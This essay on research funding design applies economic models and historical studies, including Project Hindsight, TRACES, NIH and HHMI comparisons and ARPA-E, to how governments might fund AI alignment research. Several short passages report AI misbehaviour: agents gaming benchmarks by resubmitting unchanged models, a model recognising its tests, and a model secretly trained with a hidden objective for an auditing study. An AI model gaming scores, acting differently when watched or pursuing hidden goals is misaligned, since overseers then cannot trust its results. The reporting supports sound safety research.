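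A contract that pays for failure also pays a team that did nothing. Manso's best contract for exploration deals with this by delaying most rewards. It pays nothing for an early success but pays well for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. The contract may also pay for an early failure when the new method is especially likely to fail at first.

The example meets his definition of such a case. A team trying the new idea is 1.6 times as likely to fail in the first period as one using the known method (0.8 against 0.5), and less likely to succeed in both periods (0.18 against 0.25). If a funder sees only passes and failures, two passes are mild evidence that the team used the known method.

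The funder also has to make promises that the team believes. Manso shows that a series of short contracts always does worse than a long one at encouraging exploration. If the new method takes much more effort than the known one, short contracts can't encourage exploration at all. He also describes a Bank of America team that tested new services in 25 branches. The bank set a target failure rate of 30%, but only 10% of the first year's experiments failed. The team's leader explained, "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Manso cites a laboratory experiment and a study of scientific funding that support his main prediction.

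### The case for gates and deadlines

A funder that promises to tolerate failure gives up the right to stop a bad project. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) argues that this changes which projects the funder will accept. Its example is a project with a 20% chance of passing its first stage and, if it passes, a 99% chance of success.

At the Convergence Accelerator's maximum funding levels, the first phase would cost $750,000 and the second $5 million. The project succeeds about one time in five, so a funder that stops failed projects after the first phase would expect to spend $1.75 million (0.75 + 0.2 × 5), while one that had promised both phases would spend $5.75 million. To justify the spending, a success would have to be worth about $9 million to the first funder and about $29 million to the second.

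A tolerant funder may therefore turn down the riskiest ideas, even though researchers would most like to take those ideas to it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf assume that a project isn't worth continuing after a failed first stage, and that the funder wants a return on its money. They acknowledge that a government can pay for radical work without expecting a return, as the United States did with the lunar landing. But a government with a fixed budget for alignment still loses the chance to fund something else.

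A gate also needs a test that the funder can learn from. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* gives the prototype as a typical milestone in venture capital, which lets investors learn about a project's quality at lower cost before they decide whether to continue. A prototype of an oversight method is less informative if the main doubt is about models that don't exist yet. The funder might learn more from a cheap attempt to break the method.

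A program can use gates and still follow Manso's advice if it drops ideas without punishing the people who tested them. In his model, when the principal stops the work after a failure, the best contract for exploration can include something like severance pay. A research program could similarly let a team that has disproved its own idea propose another.

Deadlines, by contrast, are meant to stop a team from drifting. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) models a project that needs two breakthroughs, such as a research result and then a finished product. The agent carrying out the project can secretly divert money to its own ends. Everybody sees the second breakthrough, but only the agent knows whether the first has happened.

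A deadline gives a team a reason to work. But as a single fixed date approaches, a team that hasn't made its first breakthrough sees little chance of finishing and stops trying. The funder can't fix this by dropping every team that reports no progress, because teams would then report progress they hadn't made.

In the best contract, the funder guarantees money up to a soft deadline. A team that reports a breakthrough gets a fairly short, firm deadline to finish, which makes a false report risky. A team that reports none by then goes on probation, and the funder may end the project at random until the team reports progress. Green and Taylor conclude that funders should tolerate some delay on complex projects when they can't assess progress directly. The Convergence Accelerator's 2022 rules were stricter, allowing extensions only in exceptional circumstances.

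The model also assumes everyone knows from the start that the project can succeed. Alignment teams often don't know whether theirs can, and finding out may be the most useful thing they do. Barnes and Christiano's discovery that dishonest debaters could hide their errors would count in this model as a failure to make the first breakthrough.

### Where the ARPA model fits

The ARPA model relies less on fixed deliverables and more on the person running the program. In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues name flexible administration and the program director's authority over projects as the model's key elements. This approach could ease the problem in the worked example. Manso finds that when a principal has even a noisy signal of what the agent did, the best contract bases pay partly on that signal and not only on results. A program director who follows the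 work closely can often tell a serious attempt that failed from a lack of effort, while a panel that meets the team once a year has less information to judge by.

Azoulay and colleagues say the model suits mission-oriented research on technologies at the start of an S-curve, in an inefficient innovation system, but they don't recommend it for all research. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits.

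Alignment meets the condition of having a mission more clearly than most foundational research does, because it has a practical goal that people outside the field can understand. Turning that goal into a technical target is difficult. A director can ask for a method that helps a weak judge catch a stronger model's coding errors, because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can yet run the equivalent test on a system that outperforms every available judge.

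**The start of an S-curve.** Several alignment methods are new and could improve a lot. Lie detectors fail simple tests, and debate has helped in only some pairings of models. But to judge where a method is on the curve, a funder needs a performance measure that tracks what the funder cares about. Work on defining honesty or a model's goals has no such measure, so a program director couldn't easily tell slow early progress from none. This condition therefore favors experimental work on oversight and interpretability over the most conceptual research.

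The condition of **an inefficient innovation system** holds where good ideas fail to find money or users without help. The system seems to work fairly well for testing tools, judging by how quickly Petri came into use. Debate-like oversight has no documented uptake of that kind. Companies may be overlooking a good idea, in which case a program could help by bringing researchers and developers together. But if the method isn't ready, a transition partner would have little to adopt. Funding for theory is less scarce since Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, so a new government program would have to show what it adds.

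Alignment as a whole therefore only partly fits the ARPA model. The model best suits problems with a convincing test, an immature method and a developer who would use the result but isn't paying for the research. A program that adopted ARPA's deadlines but didn't let its director revise them would lose much of what Azoulay and colleagues consider important.

### How much alignment progress can a funder measure?

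Applying any of these models requires knowing how well a measurement tracks what the funder values. Economic theory can't establish this for alignment, but recent experiments provide part of the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and inventing unsupported claims. They chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as scalable oversight and getting a model to report what it knows.

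The team designed its scoring to discourage narrow improvements. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score was the geometric mean of the gains, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them. The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged general abilities and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalize. A funder could copy this design by agreeing on several measures with the team it funds and keeping a final test secret.

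Even good measures create an incentive to game them. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model so that random variation might produce a better score. None of the 39 became a method the team reported.

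Success on all ten failures suggests that milestones can work for a meaningful part of alignment. But Chen and colleagues point out that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

What a funder can measure also changes over time. Debate began as a largely conceptual proposal, but researchers can now score it on programming problems. Measurement can also become harder, as when Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognize its tests. So a milestone that made sense when a team signed its contract may be a poor guide two years later. To set the right reward, a funder would also need to know how much unmeasured work its milestones displace, which it can learn only by watching what researchers do under different rules.

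## Tracing useful results back to the research behind them

Governments have looked for evidence about funding rules since the 1960s, often by working backward from successes. An evaluator picks a success, such as a missile or a medical treatment, lists the earlier findings it depended on, and records who paid for each one and why the researchers did the work. The list favors directed programs if most of the researchers were working on the sponsor's problem, and funding with fewer conditions if most were following their curiosity.

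The two best-known studies of this kind appeared within a few years of each other and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

### Twenty weapons and five inventions

The US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology between 1945 and 1963 and wanted to know what the money had produced. In *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of government scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines and a cargo aircraft.

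Each team compared a system with its predecessor and looked for science or technology that the older one hadn't used. It asked the engineers where each advance came from, then followed the trail through people and documents until it reached the originator. Each new idea and the first work showing that it was feasible counted together as one "event". The teams had about three months per system and documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a fuller search would have found.

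Sherwin and Isenson, who led the project, summarized the results in *Science* in 1967. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Almost all the science was motivated by a military or commercial need, and only about 0.3% of all events, or roughly two of the 710, came from undirected research. About 95% of the useful knowledge came from work that the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly, although industry and other agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same fields and might have been expected to supply about 40%.

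Some of the details count against deliverable-driven programs, even though these figures seem to favor them. The first Polaris missile used surprisingly little new technology, which the Hindsight team attributed partly to a schedule too tight for slow research. Before development began on three other systems, officials had assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the traces showed that it didn't. For the Lance missile, one of the three, about 41% of the events happened after development had started. The Convergence Accelerator made a similar assumption when it required topics to build on existing foundational research.

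The most widely used scientific advances came from work on information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding engineers back. An alignment program could copy this arrangement by giving theorists regular contact with the people who train and test models, without asking the theorists for a prototype.

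The National Science Foundation pays for much of America's undirected research, so it had reason to worry about Hindsight. It commissioned its own study from the IIT Research Institute in Chicago. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations: the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in a frozen gas so that chemists can study them.

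About 70% of the events in these histories were "nonmission" research, which scientists did for the sake of knowledge. Another 20% were mission-oriented research, aimed at a specific application, and 10% were development. The ferrite history begins with crystal chemistry in 1895 and runs through ceramics, telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years, before computer makers began using the material in the early 1950s.

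### Why the counts differed

Hindsight traced research back only to 1945, while TRACES went back as far as the 1850s. Critics blamed the two studies' disagreement on this difference, which can be roughly checked against the TRACES data. Twenty years before an innovation appeared, about 70% of the nonmission events behind it had already happened, but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones.

Suppose a TRACES researcher had started with 100 events and ignored everything more than 20 years old:

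| | All events | Events in the last 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nonmission research | 70 | 21 |
| Mission-oriented research | 20 | 12 |
| Development | 10 | 10 (assuming all were recent) |
| Nonmission share | 70% | 49% |

The shorter window would have cut the share of undirected research from 70% to about half. That is a large drop, but far too small to explain Hindsight's 0.3%.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study counted. Hindsight teams compared each weapon with its predecessor, which excluded any knowledge the two systems shared, however important. The TRACES researchers followed inventions from their origins to the first version, so they left out the engineering that later improved it. Hindsight's defenders note that, as the teams worked backward, events became rarer well before 1945, which suggests a longer search would have added little. But a search for improvements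 over a recent predecessor would tend to find recent events anyway.

The two studies also classified work differently. Under Hindsight's rules, developing a new material to perform a certain function counted as a technology event. TRACES researchers had looser definitions and could count the same work as nonmission research if nobody had a specific product in mind. Each study's result supported its sponsor's budget.

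Both methods also reduced history to a count of events. In *Hindsight and the Real World of Science Policy* (1971), Karl Kreilkamp, a philosopher who had worked at NSF, objected that Hindsight gave every event the same weight. The transistor changed what almost every later weapon could do, but it counted no more than a better way of making a component. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself warned readers not to draw conclusions about the value of science as a whole. It doubted that someone looking for a smaller amplifier could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

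Together, the studies suggest that the right funding depends on whether the customer wants a better version of something or the first version. A government that wants a more realistic successor to Petri, the testing toolbox, is in much the same position as the Defense Department when it replaces a missile. But the first reliable way to check the work of a more capable AI system may depend on research that nobody has yet connected to the problem.

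### Heart surgery and the choice of judges

The most influential defense of undirected research comes from medicine. Julius Comroe, a physiologist, and Robert Dripps, an anesthesiologist, asked specialists to choose the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine over the previous 30 years. They identified 529 key articles that had made those advances possible. In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), they reported that 41% of the articles described work with no clinical aim at the time, and 62% described basic research.

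The two percentages differ because a scientist can have a patient's illness in mind and still study a basic mechanism. Similarly, alignment researchers who prove a theorem about debate are doing foundational research, even though they are trying to solve a practical problem. A funder who asks only whether work is "basic" or "applied" will miss that basic research can have a practical aim.

In an earlier article about the study, Comroe and Dripps cited the discovery of blood groups, which came from basic work in immunology rather than from a program to make transfusions safe. The journal's editor urged readers to copy the article and send it to their representatives in government.

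The study's critics focused on how its authors had chosen the successes. Richard Smith, a medical editor, called the study unscientific and complained that they had consulted "40 to 50 specialists" in each field without giving the exact number, the response rate or how they combined the votes. Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) accepts that details are missing but considers the flaws minor, since other researchers could fill the gaps sensibly and repeat the work. The group campaigns for the use of animals in science, so it also has an interest in the answer.

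Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat the original study but couldn't do so reliably, and judged it too weak to justify spending more on basic research. When they used citation records to trace advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, they classed between 2% and 21% of the underlying research as basic, depending on the measure. Newborn care may simply have needed less basic science than heart surgery, but the wide range within one field shows that the result depends heavily on how basic research is defined.

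Advances in alignment would be even harder to trace this way because experts don't agree on which ones matter. A panel of interpretability researchers would probably start with a different list of successes than a panel of complexity theorists.

### Following grants forward

All three studies began with successes, so they couldn't show how often each kind of research produced nothing useful. If undirected research contributed to half of all inventions but received 90% of the money, it would be a poor investment. An evaluator who follows every grant forward can also count the ones that produced nothing useful.

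Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, traced patents back to grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of life sciences research. They took 365,380 grants awarded between 1980 and 2007, almost all that NIH made, and looked for direct links, where a patent acknowledges the grant, and indirect links, where a company's patent cites an article that the grant paid for.

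Only 8.4% of the grants had a direct link, while 31% had an indirect one. For patents on approved drugs, the figures were under 1% and 5%. Most of the practical effect therefore came through other people who read the published results. A program that required each team to say what it would deliver by the end of its own grant would have missed most of this effect.

Li and colleagues then compared basic and applied grants. Since nobody agrees on where to draw the line, they tried several definitions:

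- **Disease.** Companies' patents cited work from 35% of grants that mentioned a disease and 30% of those that didn't. The grants that didn't were slower to produce links to drugs, but those links kept accumulating for longer.
- **Patients.** Grants for research on people and grants for other research led to patents at almost identical rates.
- **Who chose the topic.** NIH had asked for proposals on a particular subject in 24% of cases. These grants did about as well as the ones whose topics researchers had proposed, with slightly more links to approved drugs.
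- **Organism.** Among grants that mentioned no disease, work on simple organisms was almost as likely to lead to patents as work on more complex ones.

The comparison between topics chosen by funders and topics chosen by researchers is the most relevant to government programs, and it gives no reason to think that research suffers when the funder chooses the problem. But it doesn't measure the effect of deadlines, because an NIH request for applications usually sets a subject and lets the team publish what it finds. It seldom makes second-year funding depend on a prototype.

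Patents are also an imperfect measure of use. Inventors sometimes cite articles for legal reasons, and the count leaves out grants that influenced an invention through a chain of papers or by training the inventor. The measure would be even worse for alignment. Petri is free to use, theorems aren't patentable, and a negative result that stops a company from relying on a bad method wouldn't lead to a patent.

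### Three alignment ideas

Alignment is a young field, so its main ideas have short publication histories. The histories below trace learning from human preferences, sparse autoencoders and debate from an early source to their use on large models. They are illustrations, not a representative sample, and someone else could reasonably choose different starting points.

**Learning from human preferences** is the most widely used of the three methods. People compare two outputs from a model and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

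The usual formula for turning choices into scores comes from Bradley and Terry, two statisticians who published it in 1952 and whose interests included taste tests of food. It gives each option a score, so that:

probability of choosing A over B = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time.

In 2011, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag applied comparisons to robots in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They were interested in swarms, where a person can hardly specify or demonstrate good behavior but can say which of two attempts looks better. In their acknowledgments, they credited Symbrion, a European Union project to build small robots that could join into larger ones. EU contracts of this type listed deliverables and due dates, so a deliverable-driven program helped pay for a precursor of the method.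 The promised product was a robot, though, and the researchers had enough freedom to work on a general learning problem along the way.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as the later papers by Akrour's group. They scaled it up to modern neural networks and taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons. The team worked mostly at OpenAI and DeepMind and thanked both companies for their support in the acknowledgments, which list no government grant.

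OpenAI then applied the method to language models. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) found that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method reached a mass product later that year with ChatGPT, five years after the 2017 paper and eleven years after the European robot work.

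In 2023, a Stanford team introduced direct preference optimization, which simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback by training a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The team's acknowledgments include a grant from the US Office of Naval Research.

In 2026, preference training remains a standard step in building chat models, usually alongside newer methods that use AI feedback or automatic checks. It clearly passes the test of application, but it does not solve the problem scalable oversight is meant to address.

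**Sparse autoencoders.** The second history starts in neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a simple network to rebuild small patches of nature photographs using as few active elements as possible. The elements came to resemble cells in the brain's visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles. Olshausen and Field were studying vision, and there were no large language models to interpret yet. The paper's acknowledgments list grants to both men from the National Institute of Mental Health, part of NIH.

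Machine learning researchers then used the idea for decades. In 2013 Makhzani and Frey published a version that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. In 2021 a team that included Olshausen used a related technique to pick out meaningful factors inside a language model.

Interest grew quickly after Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which showed how a small network can store more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. If large models do the same, a sparse autoencoder might separate the features. Two groups, one of them at Anthropic, reported success on small language models in the autumn of 2023. The other group included independent researchers, who thanked OpenAI for free use of its models and a cloud company for computing power.

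In May 2024, Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. A month later, OpenAI used Makhzani and Frey's rule to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activity. The Claude result came 28 years after the work on cat-like vision cells, but only 20 months after Anthropic's toy models.

Sparse autoencoders have influenced a large body of later work, but their reputation in 2026 is mixed, partly because of disappointing tests that led DeepMind to change direction in 2025. They still have uses. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers secretly trained a model to pursue an odd goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and sparse autoencoders were among their tools.

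The mathematics behind AI debate comes from the study of two-player games, in which one player claims to have a winning move and the other looks for a reply that defeats it. In *Alternation* (1981), Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that a computer that can reason in this back-and-forth way for a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. Much of that work was done at IBM, which had no AI system to supervise at the time.

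Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned the result into an alignment proposal at OpenAI in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They ran a small experiment in which two AI players argued over which handwritten digit was in a picture. A weak judge who saw only six pixels was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% of the time when they came from the debate.

Public funding came later in this history. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) at New York University had people debate questions about long stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges answered correctly 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a single adviser. The team credits philanthropic donors and NSF grants, including one of NSF's five-year awards for early-career faculty, which fund a researcher's broad plan and don't require a working prototype.

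An earlier NYU experiment, also with NSF support, found no benefit from a much shorter form of debate. The researchers could publish the failure, change the design and try again. A program that dropped teams after one unsuccessful demonstration might have stopped them at that point.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between large language models helped human judges reach 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. The British government then paid for some of the theory through salaries. Irving was at UK AISI when he worked on the prover-estimator rules, which fixed part of the obfuscated arguments problem.

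By late 2026 debate has passed the tests of later work and changed opinion, but not that of application.

| | Learning from preferences | Sparse autoencoders | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early source | 1952, statistics | 1996, neuroscience | 1981, complexity theory |
| First modern alignment work | 2017 | 2022 | 2018 |
| Use on large models | 2022, in products | 2024, in research | 2024, in experiments |
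| Public money in the trace | EU robotics project; US Navy grant for a later version | Mental health research grants | NSF grants for human experiments; British government salaries for theory |
| Position in 2026 | Standard in training | Useful for some research, but disputed | No documented production use |

### What the companies might have done anyway

Who gets credit in these histories depends on how far back the evaluator looks, as it did in Hindsight and TRACES. An evaluator who started in 2017 would credit AI companies with almost everything that made preference learning and sparse autoencoders work on large models. One who started in 1950 would also find publicly funded neuroscience and robotics, along with ideas from statistics and corporate research. Neither would find that any of these ideas came from a government program that had ordered an alignment prototype.

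That absence is weak evidence against such programs, because very few existed while researchers were developing the ideas. Private funders also had unusual reasons to fund the work. Preference learning made chatbots easier to sell, so OpenAI could expect a commercial return from alignment research. Debate has not yet offered such a return, which may be part of why governments and charities have paid for more of its recent development.

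In Hindsight's sample of important scientific contributions from people who weren't recognized experts, colleagues had disagreed about whether the approach was worth pursuing. The researchers who succeeded broke with the group, moved elsewhere and found new money. This pattern fits all three ideas better than either simple story about funding. Hindsight concluded that every field needs several independent funders. Debate followed a similar path when Irving took the idea from OpenAI through DeepMind and UK AISI to Resolution, although it isn't clear that disagreement caused the moves. A government program could be valuable mainly because its managers bet on different ideas from the companies.

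A trace can't establish that, however, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Olshausen and Field might have found another grant, or somebody else might have discovered sparse coding a year later. If the European Union had spent Symbrion's budget on ordinary research grants, the grants might have produced a better version of preference learning or nothing of interest.

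With enough grants, economists can estimate part of the answer. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses a quirk in how NIH awards money. Committees organized by scientific field score the applications, while institutes organized mostly by disease pay for them. Two equally promising areas of research can therefore receive different amounts because of where their applications happened to fall in the rankings. By comparing such areas, the paper estimates that an extra $10 million from NIH produced a net 2.3 more private-sector patents.

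That estimate covers the effect of more money under NIH's usual rules, not the effect of milestones. Nobody can yet run the same analysis for alignment, because the field doesn't have thousands of comparable grants or an agreed output to count. Evaluators who want to learn how deadlines and stage gates affect research have to look at fields where funders have applied different rules to similar scientists.

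## Comparisons of funding designs in other fields

The best-known comparison of funding designs comes from biomedicine, where two large American funders have long supported similar scientists under different rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for projects that researchers describe in advance. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses individual researchers and lets them decide what to study.

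Other comparisons come from small companies working for the US Air Force, from energy research and from a survey of professors. They give better evidence on who should choose the topic than on deadlines, because none of the funders changed only its deadlines.

### Freedom and tolerance for failure

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared the medical funders HHMI and NIH to test the main prediction of Manso's model, that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at a time, usually renewed them at least once, and gave those it dropped about two years to wind down. NIH reviewed its grants more often, expected the results that applicants had specified in advance, and seldom renewed a project that had gone badly.

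The team followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and compared them with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied largely on NIH funding. It gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group, then measured how each group's output changed after the appointments. This method subtracts any lead in publishing that the HHMI scientists already had.

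After their appointments, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% for citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited paper from before they joined HHMI. The subjects of their papers changed too, in ways that suggested they were trying new lines of research.

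Azoulay and colleagues see the failures as a sign that HHMI changed how its scientists worked. They argue that if HHMI had merely picked rising stars, it should have seen more successes but not more failures. The argument has some force, but the extra failures are roughly what one would expect from scientists who wrote 39% more papers. The share of weak papers stayed about the same, while the share of highly cited ones rose. The count also leaves out projects that produced no paper, which are the failures a milestone panel would care about most.

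The study's main weakness is that HHMI offered more money, more time, more freedom and a famous name all at once, and its selection panels may have spotted promise that publication records didn't show. The science blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that HHMI's approach would work as well beyond a small elite.

A government could copy the whole package for a few alignment researchers with strong records. But this study doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain if the government could afford only one part, such as longer grants.

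### What longer grants change

HHMI has since extended its appointments from five years to seven, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risks. Myers and Tham (2023) tested that idea in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* by asking scientists what they would do with a longer grant. Their survey drew responses from 4,175 professors at about 150 leading American research universities between October 2022 and March 2023.

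Each professor imagined receiving a grant that could pay for any research project. A computer chose the amount at random, from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length, from two to ten years. The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow, from a list of five:

- pursuing riskier projects
- working faster
- moving into less familiar topics
- expanding current projects
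- making results more accurate or reliable

Longer grants made professors less concerned with speed, but made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Larger grants encouraged professors to expand current projects instead of moving into new topics. Neither the length nor the size of a grant affected how many professors chose accuracy.

When a grant became 15% to 30% longer or larger, about the range of realistic changes, the share of professors choosing a given strategy moved by only one or two percentage points. HHMI's terms differed from NIH's by much more than 15% to 30%, but the survey still gives some reason to doubt that grant length alone produced HHMI's results.

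A second exercise measured how much money professors would give up for more time. On average, they would accept about $50,000 less for one extra year. Myers and Tham describe the preference with a formula in which A is the amount of the grant and D is its length:

value of a grant ∝ A^0.8 × D^0.2

Under this formula, a professor with a five-year grant of $1 million would give up about $45,000 for a sixth year. By the same formula, the third year that NSF added to Phase 2 of the Convergence Accelerator, without adding money, would be worth roughly as much to a team as another $530,000. That is only a guess, since none of the hypothetical grants exceeded $2 million.

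The professors put a low monetary value on extra time partly because their universities employ them and many expect further grants when the current one ends. In the survey, people with easier access to other funding cared more about money relative to time. A researcher at a small alignment nonprofit, whose job may depend on a single award, could value an extra year much more.

Only 3.3% of the professors who received the survey by email completed it. Respondents resembled nonrespondents in funding and publications, and Myers and Tham adjusted their estimates for differences in willingness to respond. But professors may choose differently when the money is real. The imaginary grant also didn't require a prototype at the end, so the answers don't show whether extra time matters more when a funder requires one.

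### Who chooses the topic

The Air Force gives small companies awards to develop technology that it might later buy. Traditionally it described what it wanted in detail. In one competition, it asked companies to "Develop Capability to Measure the Health of High Impedance Resistive Materials". In 2018 it added open competitions, in which a company could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

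Anduril, a military technology company, won its first government contract in an open competition in 2019 and had received at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. But Anduril already had venture capital and might have succeeded without that first contract.

Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, used a method called regression discontinuity to separate the effect of an award from a company's own promise. Three officials score each proposal independently, and the Air Force ranks the proposals by combined score and funds as many from the top as its budget allows. Companies just above the cutoff are usually about as good as those just below it, so if the ones just above later do much better, the award is probably the reason.

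The team applied this method to 2,283 companies that entered competitions between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. It gave the most weight to companies close to the cutoff for winning and followed them until early 2023. The table shows, in percentage points, how winning changed a company's chances of each outcome.

| Later outcome | Topic specified by the Air Force | Open topic |
|---|---|---|
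| Defense contract outside the small-business program | No clear effect | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | No effect | About +12 |
| At least one patent | Possibly lower | +8.9 |
| A patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | No effect | +7 |
| Further small-business awards | Probably higher | No effect |

A later defense contract is the closest measure of military adoption because the Air Force can't put a company's technology into use without one, though that contract might be for a different product. The estimate is also imprecise, but the difference between open and specified topics held up in many alternative tests.

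"No effect" means that companies that narrowly won awards on specified topics did no better than those that narrowly lost, not that the winners produced nothing. Winning seemed to improve only a company's chance of winning more awards of the same kind. The Defense Department wants to avoid this, because some companies live on small research awards without ever selling a product.

The method gives a fair comparison between winners and losers within each type of competition, but companies chose which type to enter. Open topics attracted more companies from places like Silicon Valley and companies that already had venture capital. Howell and colleagues therefore looked for signs that openness mattered even when the applicants were similar.

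Among the specified topics, the more loosely worded ones led to more and higher-quality patents. For the 507 companies that had previously entered a traditional competition, winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract by about 15 percentage points, but its effect on venture capital was no longer clear after adjusting for differences between companies. In a worst-case calculation, hidden differences between applicants could explain up to half of the gap in contracts and investment, so openness probably helped, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

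The open competitions also had shorter deadlines and clear deliverables. A first-phase open award paid about $50,000 for three months, versus $150,000 for nine months on a specified topic. During that time, the company looked for an Air Force customer and had to submit a report on whether its technology could meet an Air Force need. It could then compete for a larger award to build a prototype in one to two years. So the study is evidence against a funder choosing the solution in advance, but not against deliverables or customers.

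The Air Force result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that NIH grants on topics the agency requested did about as well as those on topics researchers proposed. The results probably differ because NIH usually requests work on a subject, while the Air Force often requested a product. The US Energy Department also names broad subjects in its small-business competitions, such as solar hardware and software. Howell found in 2017 that those awards increased later patenting and investment.

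An alignment program could apply this by specifying the problem and leaving the method open. It might ask for ways to help a weaker judge catch a stronger model's errors, without requiring debate or a new interpretability tool. Researchers could then propose ideas the program's managers hadn't heard of. Howell and colleagues think open topics worked for much the same reason, since they let companies offer technology that the military didn't know it needed.

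But many of those companies were adapting products they already planned to sell to civilians. Applicants to an open call in alignment would have less existing work to adapt on problems where no method works yet. The call would also need reviewers who could compare, say, a lie detector with a theorem. The Air Force scored all its proposals on technical merit, the team and commercial potential, and the last criterion would put most theorists at a disadvantage.

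### Active management in energy research

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), an attempt to apply DARPA's methods to energy, made its first awards in fiscal year 2010. Its program directors have the usual powers of the ARPA model. They serve three-year terms, according to the US National Academies, and Physics Today reports that they can quickly end a project that isn't making progress.

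The rest of the Energy Department divides its research more traditionally, with the Office of Science paying mainly for basic research and the technology offices paying for applied work. *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018) compares nearly 4,000 awards that the department made between fiscal years 2010 and 2015, mostly to companies and universities. Goldstein and Narayanamurti searched databases for papers and patents linked to each award.

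In an April 2017 working paper, Goldstein and Narayanamurti found that ARPA-E awards were significantly more likely to produce both a paper and a patent than similar awards from elsewhere in the Department of Energy, with odds at least five times higher. They also found that the extra inventions hadn't come at the expense of scientific papers.

The think tank ITIF (2018) reported this as "five times more likely", which isn't quite the same as five times the odds. Suppose 10% of ordinary awards led to both a paper and a patent, or odds of 1 to 9. Five times those odds would be 5 to 9, or a chance of about 36%, so ARPA-E awards would be 3.6 times as likely to produce both. ITIF also reports that ARPA-E projects averaged 2.42 papers and 0.52 patents each.

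This is the strongest evidence that a closely managed program can produce both knowledge and inventions. It counts against the view that researchers working toward a manager's technical target will stop contributing to science. Award length doesn't explain the result either. As a consultant to the National Academies, Goldstein made a similar comparison that adjusted for the length, size and year of each award and the type of organization that received it.

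This comparison is less favorable to ARPA-E than it first appears. An office that funds basic science will naturally produce few patents, and one that funds applied work may produce few papers. ARPA-E chose projects that fell between the two, so some of its advantage could come from the kind of work it selected rather than how it managed that work. The comparison also counts all papers equally, whether or not they explain anything important.

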